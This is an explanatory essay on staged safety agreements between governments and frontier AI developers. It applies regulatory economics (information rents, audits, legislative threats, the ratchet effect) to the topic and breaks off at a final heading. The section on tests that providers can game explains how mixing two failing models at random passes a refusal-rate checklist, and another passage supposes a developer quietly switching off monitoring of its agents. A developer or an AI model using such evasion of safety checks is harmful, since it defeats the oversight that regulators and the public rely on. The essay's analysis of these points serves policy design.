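# Staged agreements between governments and frontier AI developers

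## What a staged agreement is and where leverage comes from

A staged agreement between a government and a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability) sets the company's obligations for successive periods or steps, usually making them stricter over time. In return the company gets money, computing power, access to a market or freedom from harsher rules. CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. These companies know far more about their models than any official does. Do dates and steps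 give a government leverage over them, or do they only record what the companies would have done anyway?

### The six parts

Any staged agreement has six elements: parties, an obligation, a target, a period, verification and a consequence. The European Commission's *Environmental Agreements at Community Level* (2002), a policy paper on agreements between public authorities and polluting industries, gives a hypothetical example with all six. The parties are the authorities and the makers of a product. The obligation is to recycle the product, and the target, the stated result by which the authorities judge the makers, is a recycling rate of 60 per cent. The period runs to a fixed deadline, with lower rates due at earlier dates. Verification is the monitoring that shows the authorities what rate the makers have reached. The consequence is a set of extra measures, written into the law from the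 start, that take effect if the makers miss the interim rates and look likely to miss the final one.

The European Commission had drawn up a similar list six years earlier in its *Commission Recommendation of 9 December 1996 concerning Environmental Agreements implementing Community directives* (1996). It said that agreements should "in all cases" be enforceable contracts, set numerical objectives with intermediate deadlines, and provide for monitoring and regular reports. It asked for verification of the results, and for sanctions such as fines or the loss of a permit, only "where appropriate", so governments could most easily leave out the parts that would hurt a firm most.

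A target can name an action or a result. Actions are easy to check, but they may do little to advance the goal. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a report for the OECD, give the example of Responsible Care, a safety programme of the Canadian chemical industry. Outside assessors visited each plant to check whether it followed the programme's codes of practice, but they did not check what it emitted. The December 2026 steps are also all actions, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

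Commitments to results are closer to what a state wants, but they need a baseline, an estimate of what the firm would have done without an agreement. In the mid-1990s German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20 per cent by 2005. Börkey and Lévêque cite critics who calculated that this meant improving by 1.2 per cent a year, when energy efficiency had already been improving by 1.8 per cent a year from 1970 to 1993. Officials who negotiate with an AI developer have no twenty-year data series to compare with its offer.

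### Five legal forms

The word "agreement" is a poor guide to what happens when a firm breaks one. The Commission noted in 2002 that people also used it for industry commitments that were legally one-sided. Many AI agreements are one-sided commitments of this kind, and no court would enforce them as contracts.

The weakest form is the public pledge, in which a company announces what it will do and risks embarrassment if it fails to do so. The December dates come from such a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. According to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*, the Accord creates no offence, no fine and no power to block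 a model. Existing law still applies to the signatories, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices with or without the Accord. The law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency has opened an investigation into possible practices of this kind at several AI companies.

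A memorandum of understanding is a text that both sides draft, usually with a clause stating that it binds neither. One example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), between OpenAI and Britain's technology ministry, DSIT. It is "voluntary, not legally binding" by its own terms, and its passage on safety lists a programme for sharing technical information among the things the partnership "may include". If OpenAI stopped sharing, the ministry could protest or end the partnership, but it would have no grounds to sue.

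Procurement and funding contracts give the state financial leverage. It can withhold payment or end the contract, and sometimes it can recover what it has already paid. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a critique of the Pentagon's AI deals, Tillipman (2026) warns against expecting much more from these contracts. In a dispute over an ordinary US federal contract, the contractor normally has to keep working and seek relief later, usually in the form of money. The Pentagon appears to buy much of its frontier AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rules for federal contracts and give each side only the remedies it negotiated. A contract also binds only those who signed it, so it doesn't constrain rival developers.

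An undertaking to a law enforcer is a firm's promise to change its conduct, made to an authority that has a case against the firm or could bring one. In return, the authority holds off on the case. If the firm breaks the promise, the authority can reopen the case or, under many statutes, punish the breach itself. The state has this leverage before bargaining begins, which is not true of a pledge or a memorandum.

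A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and a firm that breaches its conditions can lose the right to operate. The United States has no federal licence for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new models before release. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

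Governments can combine these forms. In the Dutch environmental "covenants" of the 1990s, which Börkey and Lévêque describe, the government and an industry association first signed a declaration of intent that had no legal force and set targets for 1995, 2000 and 2010. Individual firms then signed contracts that made them liable in civil court. Each firm, or the whole branch in more uniform industries, drew up a plan, which local authorities incorporated into the firms' operating licences. If the authorities kept rejecting a firm's plans, it faced a stricter licence. In a sample of seven EU countries, 90 per cent of the Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 2 per cent of the German ones and none of the Italian ones.

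### Four ways of staging

A second choice is what moves the parties from one step to the next. The examples below are invented, and all serve the same safety goal of keeping a developer's AI agents (models that act on computer systems by themselves) out of computers they have no permission to enter.

| Way of staging | What starts the next step | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date | By June the developer logs everything its agents do. By December an outside auditor checks the logs. By the following June every agent has an automatic cut-off. |
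| Rising performance level | A new period with a stricter score | In a test of 1,000 tempting situations, the agents may break in 20 times in the first year, 5 times in the second and once in the third. |
| Capability trigger | A test showing that the model can do a certain thing | If a model can break into a well-defended test network without human help, the developer runs it only on machines with no internet connection until outside testers approve its controls. |
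| Funding released step by step | Proof that the developer has finished the last step | The state promises $300 million of computing power in three parts. It hands over the second part once outside testers confirm that the developer's monitoring catches 19 of 20 staged break-ins. |

When stages are tied to dates, anyone can see when a deadline has passed, but with AI, a model may acquire a dangerous ability well before the date set for the matching safeguard. Tying stages to rising performance levels focuses the agreement on results, but a firm that expects a good score this year to bring a harder target next year has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

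Capability triggers tie safeguards to dangers through rules of the form "if the model can do X, then the developer must do Y", so they depend on the test for X. The June 2026 order has a trigger of this type. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process for deciding whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", with a focus on its ability to attack computer systems. The review that follows is voluntary, so a positive result does not oblige the developer to do anything. If it did impose a burdensome obligation, a developer would benefit from its model doing badly on the test.

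Funding a developer in stages gives a government leverage because it can withhold later payments, as in South Korea's staged contest for national AI models. This leverage shrinks with each payment and ends with the last one, and it is weak from the start if the firm has plenty of private money.

Steps also have to come in a workable order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI framework for listing requirements such as third-party audits and comparable transparency reports without stating their prerequisites. The order of the December 2026 dates raises a similar doubt, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Without a standard to apply, an auditor can do little except describe what it finds.

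### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

A firm that knows more than the state poses two problems, which call for different remedies. The first is hidden knowledge, meaning what the firm knows before it signs and the state does not, such as what compliance would cost or what its unreleased models can do. The second is hidden action, meaning what the firm does after signing that the state cannot see.

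The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey of the work for which the French economist won the Nobel prize, sets out both in a model of a regulator who buys a service from a firm. The firm's cost is

C = β − e

where β is how costly the work is for this firm by nature and e is the saving it makes by effort. The regulator sees C and neither of the other two. A bill of $50 million may come from a firm with a natural cost of $50 million that made no effort, or from one with a natural cost of $70 million that worked hard and saved $20 million. A regulator who cannot tell these firms apart does not know which of them to praise, or how low a bill to demand.

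The same problems arise in AI, with a safety target in place of the bill. Because the state doesn't know what a standard would cost to meet, a developer that could meet it for $5 million has a strong incentive to say $50 million, and the state may settle for something easier. Hidden action undermines verification, as when a developer reports that it monitors all its agents but has switched the monitoring off for an urgent internal project. More inspection after the signing helps with hidden action but doesn't fix a target that was too low from the start. When a developer misses a target, the state also may not know whether the firm was lazy or the task was harder than anyone thought. Trump conceded part of this when the companies signed the Accord. According to Duball, he told reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody get into the models because they are so complex.

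### Leverage

Leverage is how much worse off a firm can expect to be if it refuses or fails than if it complies. It equals the consequence multiplied by the chance that somebody detects the failure. The size of the consequence depends on the firm's fallback, meaning what happens to the firm if there is no agreement or the agreement ends:

leverage = chance of detection × (value of the deal − value of the fallback)

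Suppose a state gives a developer computing power worth $100 million, on condition that it runs a safety programme that costs $40 million. If the developer skips the programme and the state finds out, it loses the computing power, and if it has no other supplier, it loses the full $100 million. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, leverage is $30 million, which is less than the programme costs, so a developer that looks only at money skips it. At 50 per cent, leverage is $50 million and the programme is worth running.

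Now suppose a private investor is ready to replace the state's computing power with $70 million worth of its own. The consequence of being caught shrinks to $30 million, which is $10 million too little to deter the developer even if detection is certain, so better inspection cannot solve the problem. The developer does best by signing, taking the computing power, skipping the programme and hoping to avoid detection. Making the agreement legally binding may not solve it either, since a binding contract with a trivial penalty may give a state less leverage than a pledge backed by a serious threat.

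Often the threat is a law that does not exist yet. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model in which firms join voluntary agreements because legislation looms in the background. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, asked when a firm would keep such an agreement if no court could enforce it. In his model the firm complies only if

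C(B) ≤ δ [C(L) + x(L)]

The left side, B, is the cost of the clean-up the firm has promised. The right side adds the cost of the clean-up a law would impose, L, to what the firm would spend on lobbying to soften that law, x. This total is multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1, because the law would arrive later and firms care less about later costs. If the law and the lobbying would together cost $80 million and the firm counts future money at half its value, it will keep a promise that costs up to $40 million. A firm that discounts the future heavily may sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law.

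Denmark made such delay unprofitable for firms that were caught. Firms in its carbon dioxide scheme of the 1990s paid a reduced tax in return for energy-saving investments. Börkey and Lévêque report that those that failed to make the investments had to pay the full tax from then on and repay what they had avoided.

The threat of legislation behind the Accord looks weak at present. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a passage from its text that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. But Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. In Glachant's terms, a signatory would therefore have reason to give the right-hand side little weight.

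The state can also fall back on cutting the developer off. If its own agencies depend on the developer's models, however, doing so hurts both sides, and the developer may reasonably doubt that the state will do it.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

No staged AI safety agreement is known to have run through several periods. The first deadlines under the Accord fall on 31 December 2026, so nobody can yet compare a second period with a first, or see how the White House treats a company that is late. All the other evidence is indirect. Economists can work out what a firm has reason to do, given assumptions about what it knows and wants. Agreements on energy and car emissions have run for decades, but in industries where officials could measure the results. The AI companies' earlier promises show how they behave after signing something, though most of those promises had no schedule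 or penalty. Cases where a government has used force against a developer or written an agreement into law bear more directly on leverage, but they are few and recent.

Even a long record of agreements may not show whether they work. The OECD's 1999 survey listed 312 environmental agreements in EU member states, but when the European Commission summarised the survey three years later, it reported that there was still little quantitative evidence of their effect on the environment.

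## How theory treats one agreement with a better-informed firm

Economists have studied what a government can get from a better-informed firm since the early 1980s. Most had suppliers of electricity, water or telephone lines in mind, but the reasoning applies to any buyer who cannot see what compliance costs the seller. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) considered a monopoly whose costs the regulator does not know. The regulator asks the firm to report its costs and sets the price and the subsidy according to the answer.

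A firm in this position wants to exaggerate its costs, so the regulator has to make honesty more profitable. It does this by offering a menu of deals, each combining an obligation with a payment. If the regulator has designed the menu well, a low-cost firm earns most from the demanding deal and a high-cost firm from the modest one, so the firm's choice reveals whether its costs are low or high. A theorem called the revelation principle shows that no more elaborate procedure can do better.

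### A worked example

Suppose a state wants a developer to reduce the risk from its models and can measure the reduction in units, q. Each unit is worth 12 to the state, with all sums in millions of dollars. The reduction costs the developer

cost = θq²/2

so each further unit costs more than the one before. For a firm that finds safety work cheap, θ is 1, and for a firm that finds it costly, θ is 2. The developer knows its own θ, while the state knows only that the two values are equally likely.

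If the state knew θ, it would ask for more units until the next one cost as much as it was worth, which happens at 12 units for the cheap firm and 6 for the costly one. The state would pay each firm exactly its cost, 72 or 36. Its surplus, the value of the units minus the payment, would be 72 with the cheap firm and 36 with the costly one, or 54 on average.

Now suppose the state offers those two deals without knowing θ. The cheap firm earns nothing from the deal meant for it, because the payment of 72 only covers its cost. If it poses as the costly firm, it receives 36 for 6 units that cost it 18, so it gains 18. Both kinds of firm therefore take the small deal, and the state's surplus falls to 36.

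The state can stop the cheap firm from posing as the costly one by raising the payment for 12 units to 90, so that the firm gains 18 by being honest, as much as it would by posing. Economists call this gain an information rent, because the firm earns it only when the state doesn't know its costs. The state's surplus is then 54 with the cheap firm and 36 with the costly one, or 45 on average.

The state can do better still by asking less of the costly firm. The cheap firm's rent equals the profit it could make by posing as the costly firm and taking the small deal, and that profit falls with the quantity. If the state cuts the small deal from 6 units to 4 and pays 16 for them, it loses 4 of surplus when the firm is costly. When the firm is cheap, it saves 10, because the rent falls from 18 to 8. Cutting below 4 units would lose more than it saved. The best menu is therefore 12 units for 80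 or 4 units for 16, which gives the state an expected surplus of 48.

| What the state does | Cheap firm's deal | Costly firm's deal | Cheap firm's rent | State's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ and pays each firm its cost | 12 for 72 | 6 for 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Offers the same two deals without knowing θ | 6 for 36 | 6 for 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Raises the payment for the large deal | 12 for 90 | 6 for 36 | 18 | 45 |
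| Also shrinks the small deal | 12 for 80 | 4 for 16 | 8 | 48 |

Under the best menu, the low-cost firm is indifferent between the deals, and a slightly higher payment for its own deal would make it choose that one. The high-cost firm has no reason to pose as the low-cost firm, because 12 units would cost it 144.

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, derive the same pattern more generally for a regulated monopoly that sells to the public. The low-cost firm produces the efficient amount and keeps a rent, while the high-cost firm produces too little and keeps none. The more likely the firm is to have low costs, the less the regulator asks a high-cost firm to produce. In the example, a state that was 90 per cent sure of facing the low-cost firm would ask the high-cost firm for only about 1.1 units. An easy option may therefore be part of a sensible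 staged agreement.

The size of the cut also depends on how much the state values company profits. The state in the example counts a dollar of rent as a dollar lost. Armstrong and Sappington show that a regulator who values the firm's profit as highly as the public's gain has no reason to hold down the high-cost firm's output. In the example, such a state would leave the small deal at 6 units and let the low-cost firm keep its rent of 18. A government that wants its developers to grow may value their profits almost that highly.

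### What counts as payment, and what else the state can observe

The state can offer computing power, access or lighter rules instead of money, but the menu works only if the state can give more to the firm that does more. It can grant computing power in any quantity, but it would struggle to divide permission to sell in a country into a portion worth 80 and another worth 16. If it relaxes a rule that guards against the same risk as the agreement, it also loses some of what it gains from the agreement.

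Some governments cannot offer developers money. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, solved Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator who can neither subsidise nor tax the firm. Under certain conditions the best policy is a price cap, and it can be best to set terms that drive high-cost firms out. The counterpart in AI safety would be a single standard for all developers, and the government would have to choose between a standard that every developer can afford to meet and a stricter one that some cannot.

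In a 1986 model that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended in a 1993 book, the state knows more than Baron and Myerson's regulator because it sees the firm's final costs. It offers a menu of contracts that runs from a fixed price, under which the firm keeps whatever it saves, to reimbursement of costs with little added profit. A firm that expects low costs takes the fixed price, while a high-cost firm takes reimbursement and so has little reason to economise. Armstrong and Sappington explain that the state accepts this waste to hold down the low-cost firm's rent. A developer could likewise choose between a fixed grant for meeting a safety target and repayment of its audited safety spending.

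Audits can also reduce the rent. In Baron and Besanko (1984), *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, the regulator audits when the firm reports high costs, and orders a refund if actual costs are lower than the report implied. Suppose the state in the example audits every firm that claims to be costly, detects a false claim half the time and then takes back the whole payment. A cheap firm that claimed to be costly to get the original small deal would spend 18 for a one-half chance of keeping 36, so it would gain nothing on average. The state could then offer the two full-information deals and expect 54, less the cost of the audits.

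Sometimes the firm's incentives to lie cancel out. Armstrong and Sappington describe a case in which a firm with low running costs has high fixed costs, so it cannot exaggerate its running costs without understating its fixed costs. Suppose the cheap developer's costs are low only because it has a research team that costs 30, which the large deal covers. If it posed as the costly firm, it would gain 18 on the work but lose the 30 for the team. The state would get honest answers without paying any rent. This works only if the state knows that cheap safety work and expensive research teams go together.

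### Agreements made under threat of a law

In the models so far a firm signs because the state pays it. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, are the usual reference for firms that sign because they fear a law. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes on Charles Kolstad's textbook of environmental economics, gives the game in three moves. The regulator offers an agreement, the firm accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p. The firm accepts if

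cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the law

If the law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the developer will accept an agreement that costs up to $30 million. The notes also assume that clean-up is cheaper under an agreement, because the firm can choose its own methods. In their exercise, a unit of clean-up costs 20 under a law and 10 under an agreement, so a 50 per cent chance of a law is enough to make the firm accept everything the law would have required.

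A threat has an advantage over a menu because it can get a firm to sign without payment. In the worked example, suppose that a law requiring 6 units has a one-in-four chance of passing. The law would cost the low-cost firm 18 and the high-cost firm 36, so their expected costs are 4.5 and 9, which is what 3 units would cost each of them. Both firms will therefore sign for up to 3 units without payment. The state does not need to know which firm it faces, because a firm with higher compliance costs also expects to lose more from the law. But the state gets the same 3 units from both, although the low-cost firm could efficiently deliver 12.

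A state that counts only the risk reduction expects 1.5 units from waiting for the law, so any agreement above 1.5 leaves it better off. The ceiling is 3 units, and bargaining decides where between 1.5 and 3 the parties settle. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that its strictness depends on the probability of a law. A signed agreement between a government and a developer is therefore weak evidence that the government had much leverage.

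Firms can also lower p, the probability that the law passes, by lobbying. As Glachant notes, Segerson and Miceli took this probability as given, while later authors let it fall as the law becomes more expensive for industry, because industry then lobbies harder. A bill that would cost a developer $100 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing is no greater a threat than one that would cost $60 million and has a 50 per cent chance, since both have an expected cost of $30 million. In Glachant's own model, a legislature that resists lobbying passes a stricter law if it has to legislate, and the prospect of that law gives firms a reason to keep their promises in the meantime.

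The regulator negotiating an agreement may not want what the public wants. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, concluded that agreements that raise firms' costs and still reduce social welfare "can not be ruled out". In the later published version of Hansen's model, as Glachant describes it, a politically biased regulator makes the agreement under threat from a legislature that seeks the public good. The agreement can then benefit both the regulator and the firm by keeping the legislature from intervening.

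When several firms face the same threatened law, each would like the others to do the work that prevents it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) examines the problem for farmers whose fertiliser and manure run off into the same lake. The regulator cannot see what any one farm discharges and does not know the farms' costs, but it can test the water. It announces a standard for the lake and lets the farmers meet it however they like. If they fail, it will pay to learn their costs and impose a permanent tax based on the pollution in the lake.

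Such a threat can get the lake cleaned at the lowest total cost without the state collecting the tax or studying the farms. A threat to cut subsidies can do the same. But when the farms differ, some may still leave the work to others unless the state can apply the tax retroactively. The threat must also be credible and continue after the first success, since farmers who no longer fear a tax can stop their efforts.

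This model is perhaps the most encouraging one here for a state that faces AI developers, because the state needs to do so little at the outset. A government could set a common safety standard and threaten the whole industry with intrusive inspections and a levy if the industry misses it. But Segerson and Wu's regulator can sample the lake to learn whether the farmers have succeeded, and a government may have no comparable test for AI safety.

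### Neglect of what nobody measures

A safety agreement usually has several aims, and officials can measure only some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models this problem with an agent who divides effort between tasks that the employer can measure well, badly or not at all. If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others, a reward for the measured task increases effort on that task and reduces effort on the rest. In the familiar example, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores drills them for the test and neglects curiosity and clear thinking.

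Suppose a developer employs ten safety researchers for its own reasons, such as its reputation. Five train the model to refuse the harmful requests in a public test, and five look for dangerous behaviour that no test covers yet. Each kind of work is of little use without the other, so suppose the benefit is the product of the two numbers, 5 × 5 = 25. The state then offers extra computing power for each point on the public test. The developer moves all ten researchers to the test, and the score rises, but the benefit falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

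Better measurement of the test score would not help, since the state already measures it perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even if it can measure one of the tasks without error. A flat wage works only if the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without further reward. They also suggest separating the tasks, so that one person is strongly rewarded for the measurable work and another does the rest for a fixed salary. An agreement could copy this by requiring a developer to keep a separate research team with its own budget, which does not depend on any score.

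The result is a reason to be cautious about ambitious numerical targets, but it doesn't support having no targets. If a developer would do almost no safety work unprompted, a narrow target can displace very little of it.

### Tests that providers can game

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who can question a model but cannot look inside it. The regulator sees only a limited number of answers, so a non-compliant model may pass by luck. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets the most it may earn based on its model's test results, up to a cap. The aim is for every provider with a non-compliant model to expect a loss and stay out, and for every compliant provider to expect a profit.

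A conventional pass-or-fail test cannot guarantee this if the prize is large. A provider with a bad model will enter when

chance of passing by mistake × value of the market > entry fee

With a fee of $10 million and a market worth $10 billion, the test would have to wrongly pass fewer than one bad model in 1,000 to keep non-compliant providers out. But a stricter test also fails more good models by chance. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with a fee worth 15 per cent of the market, a very strict test kept out compliant providers too.

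Their main theorem is that the regulator can reach its aim only if every random mixture of models that break the rule also breaks it. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.) Many natural rules do not meet the mixture condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 70 per cent of requests for help with hacking and at least 70 per cent of requests about biological weapons. Model A refuses all the hacking requests and half of the weapons requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B at random, with equal probability, refuses 75 per cent of each kind and passes, though neither model has improved and a persistent user can ask again.

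To close this gap, the regulator would have to treat every possible mixture of failing models as failing. In the invented example, that means requiring an average refusal rate of at least 85 per cent, which would exclude an honest model that refuses 80 per cent of each kind. The problem arises with any checklist in which a provider must pass every item, and AI safety agreements are often checklists. Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average instead, but an average lets a provider offset weakness in one area with strength in another.

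Singh and colleagues tested their licences on image classifiers that had to tell water birds from land birds. One model relied heavily on the background of the picture, which the rule forbade, and it could not earn back its fee of 15. A model trained to depend less on the background reached the maximum licence of 250. This shows that the mathematics can work on a small problem when the regulator knows the flaw and has built its rule around it. The theory also assumes that providers maximise expected profit and don't coordinate with each other. Singh and colleagues warn that a firm may satisfy a narrow test while its model keeps a harmful ability, and that placing the burden of proof on providers may favour large incumbents.

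### A safety floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask which firms a safety target should bind. A general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Each can make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. They share the revenue, which grows as the product becomes safer. The state sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them and enforces it strictly.

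In the simplest case, with equal shares, each firm earns half the product's safety level minus the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, the product's safety level is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the state then requires the specialist alone to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The product becomes less safe than it was without the rule, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

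Laufer and colleagues proved that in this one-dimensional model, as long as both firms share the revenue, there is always some weak floor on the specialist alone that backfires in this way. They also found the effect in simulations where firms choose performance as well as safety. Floors on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must contribute 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without any rule. Both firms would have liked to agree to this beforehand, but neither could trust the other to keep its word. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

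The model gives a reason not to start a staged agreement with a target just below current practice, at least where the target binds only firms that adapt other companies' models. It does not show that a weak target for the original developer would backfire. It also leaves out most of the difficulty that this section began with, because it assumes that the state can observe safety exactly and that neither firm hides anything. Finally, it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which may not hold for dangers to people who never bought it.

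### Which assumptions fail for frontier AI

Armstrong and Sappington say that the regulator in this theory is imperfectly informed but knows precisely how its knowledge is limited. In the worked example, the state knows that θ is either 1 or 2, but not which. If θ is really 0.5, the developer takes the deal of 12 units for 80, spends 36 and keeps 44, and the state never learns that it could have asked for 24 units. If θ is really 3, the developer refuses both deals, because even the small one would cost it 24 and pay only 16, although 4 units for 24 would have suited both sides.

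A cautious state can do without the probabilities. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, surveys a Russian school of research that judges a scheme by its worst result across all possible values of θ. By that standard, the state in the example should offer 12 units for 90 or 6 for 36, which guarantees it a surplus of 36. The menu with the best average guarantees only 32. But the state still needs to know the highest possible cost, and it is hard to see how officials could find that for safeguards nobody has built yet.

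The theory assumes that the firm knows its own costs exactly, but a developer may not. It can promise in good faith to make its next model safe against some kind of misuse and then find the task far harder than it expected. A developer that signs for 12 units believing that θ is 1, and then discovers that it is 2, has to spend 144 to earn 80. It then has a strong reason to miss the target without saying so, even though it was honest when it signed.

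These models also assume that the state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Armstrong and Sappington say economists generally make this assumption "for technical convenience rather than for realism". A frontier developer with a good fallback can bargain. If it could earn 10 elsewhere by refusing, the state would have to add 10 to both payments in its menu, and the state's expected surplus would fall from 48 to 38. Models of a single agreement also leave out the ratchet effect, even though a firm that picks the large deal reveals its low cost.

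The most damaging failure is that officials cannot measure q directly. An electricity regulator can read a meter, but no instrument counts units of reduced risk from an AI model. Officials have test scores, which miss some dangers, and the developer's own reports. If they cannot tell 12 units from 4, the cheap firm can sign for 12, deliver 4 and keep 72, while the state pays 80 for something worth 48 to it. A state that foresaw this would sign nothing and get a surplus of 0. In the example, measuring q raises the state's surplus from 0 to 48, and also learning the firm's costs raises it only to 54.

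## How theory treats targets that rise from period to period

Once a firm has revealed its low costs by picking the large deal, the state can offer it less for the same work the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in Soviet factories.

### Soviet targets

Soviet factory managers earned a bonus of 40 to 60 per cent of their monthly salary for meeting the annual output target, and more for exceeding it. According to Linz's encyclopedia article *Ratchet Effect*, planners then set the next target "from the achieved level", without a matching increase in materials. A manager who beat the target one year was therefore more likely to miss the next year's target and lose the bonus.

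Managers responded by avoiding visible success. They saved materials for the following year, traded them for cash or favours, or produced extra goods without recording them. A developer could similarly finish a safeguard without announcing it.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a firm that weighs today's reward against harder targets later. In a simple case, a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. Planners raise the next target by a share λ of any excess, and the manager discounts future income at a rate of r a year. An extra unit is then worth

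b × r / (r + λ)

to the manager. If the bonus is 100 roubles, the share 30 per cent and the discount rate 10 per cent, the extra unit brings in 100 roubles now and costs 75 in later bonuses, because the higher target fades only slowly. Three-quarters of the incentive has gone.

### The example over two periods

The manager in this calculation knows the rule, but planners seldom bind themselves to one, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) observed in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. A new planner may not feel obliged to honour a predecessor's scheme, and drawing up plans for years ahead that allow for everything the state may learn in the meantime takes a lot of work.

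Suppose the state and the developer from the earlier example meet twice, the developer's costs stay the same, and the state cannot promise anything about period 2. In period 1 the state offers the best one-period menu, which is 12 units of risk reduction for $80 million or 4 units for $16 million. A cheap firm that takes the large deal earns a rent of $8 million. The state then knows that the firm is cheap, so in period 2 it offers $72 million for 12 units, which exactly covers the firm's cost and leaves it no rent.

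If the cheap firm poses as costly, it receives 16 for 4 units that cost it 8, so it gains 8 in period 1. The state kept the small deal small only to discourage cheap firms from taking it, so once it believes the firm is costly, it offers 36 for 6 units in period 2. Those units cost the cheap firm 18, so it gains another 18. Posing earns the firm 26 in total, while honesty earns it only 8, so the state has to pay 98 for the large deal in period 1 to make honesty worthwhile.

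In *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects*, Fiocco and Strausz (2014) identify the temptation to enlarge the small deal as a crucial cause of the problem. They suggest that a legislature appoint a regulator who gives no weight to company profits and is therefore less inclined to enlarge the deal. This helps when low-cost firms are relatively likely. The state in the example already gives profits no weight, so this remedy would not help it.

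Period 2 may also matter more than period 1, because it lasts longer or involves more customers. If it weighs w times as much, the payment that makes a cheap firm honest is

80 + 18w

When w is 5, the large deal pays 170. A high-cost firm can deliver the 12 units for 144, so it will take the deal, keep the remaining 26 and refuse to sign in period 2. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". The scheme fails once w passes about 3.6, because the payment then exceeds the firm's cost of 144.

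The state could keep high-cost firms from taking the large deal by making that deal larger. But if period 2 has a weight of 5, the state would have to ask for 14 units and pay 196 for them, when they are worth only 168 to it. It does better to offer every firm the same 6 units for 36 in period 1 and learn nothing about their costs. The table gives the state's expected surplus over both periods, with period 2 multiplied by its weight.

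| What the state does | Period 2 weighs the same | Period 2 weighs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Binds itself to the one-period menu in both periods | 96 | 288 |
| Cannot bind itself, and pays for honesty in period 1 | 93 | 272 |
| Cannot bind itself, and offers one deal to all in period 1 | 84 | 276 |

Freixas and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model with two types of firm. A productive firm reveals itself if it would lose more today by hiding than it would gain later. If the later gain is large enough, it always hides, and in between it hides some of the time. They also found that a planner may shut out the less productive firm in the first period, even if it would keep that firm in a one-off deal. A productive firm can then hide only by producing nothing.

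The problem gets worse when firms' costs can lie anywhere in a range. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) proved that no first-period scheme can then make every firm reveal its costs, even if the future matters little. A firm that imitates one with slightly higher costs loses almost nothing in the first period, because a deal close to its best one is nearly as good. It then earns a rent in the next period because the state overestimates its costs. When the range of costs is narrow, the best simple scheme is a single target for everyone. An easy, uniform first target may therefore be a sensible response to the ratchet effect as well as a sign of weak bargaining.

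### Does the ratchet apply to AI?

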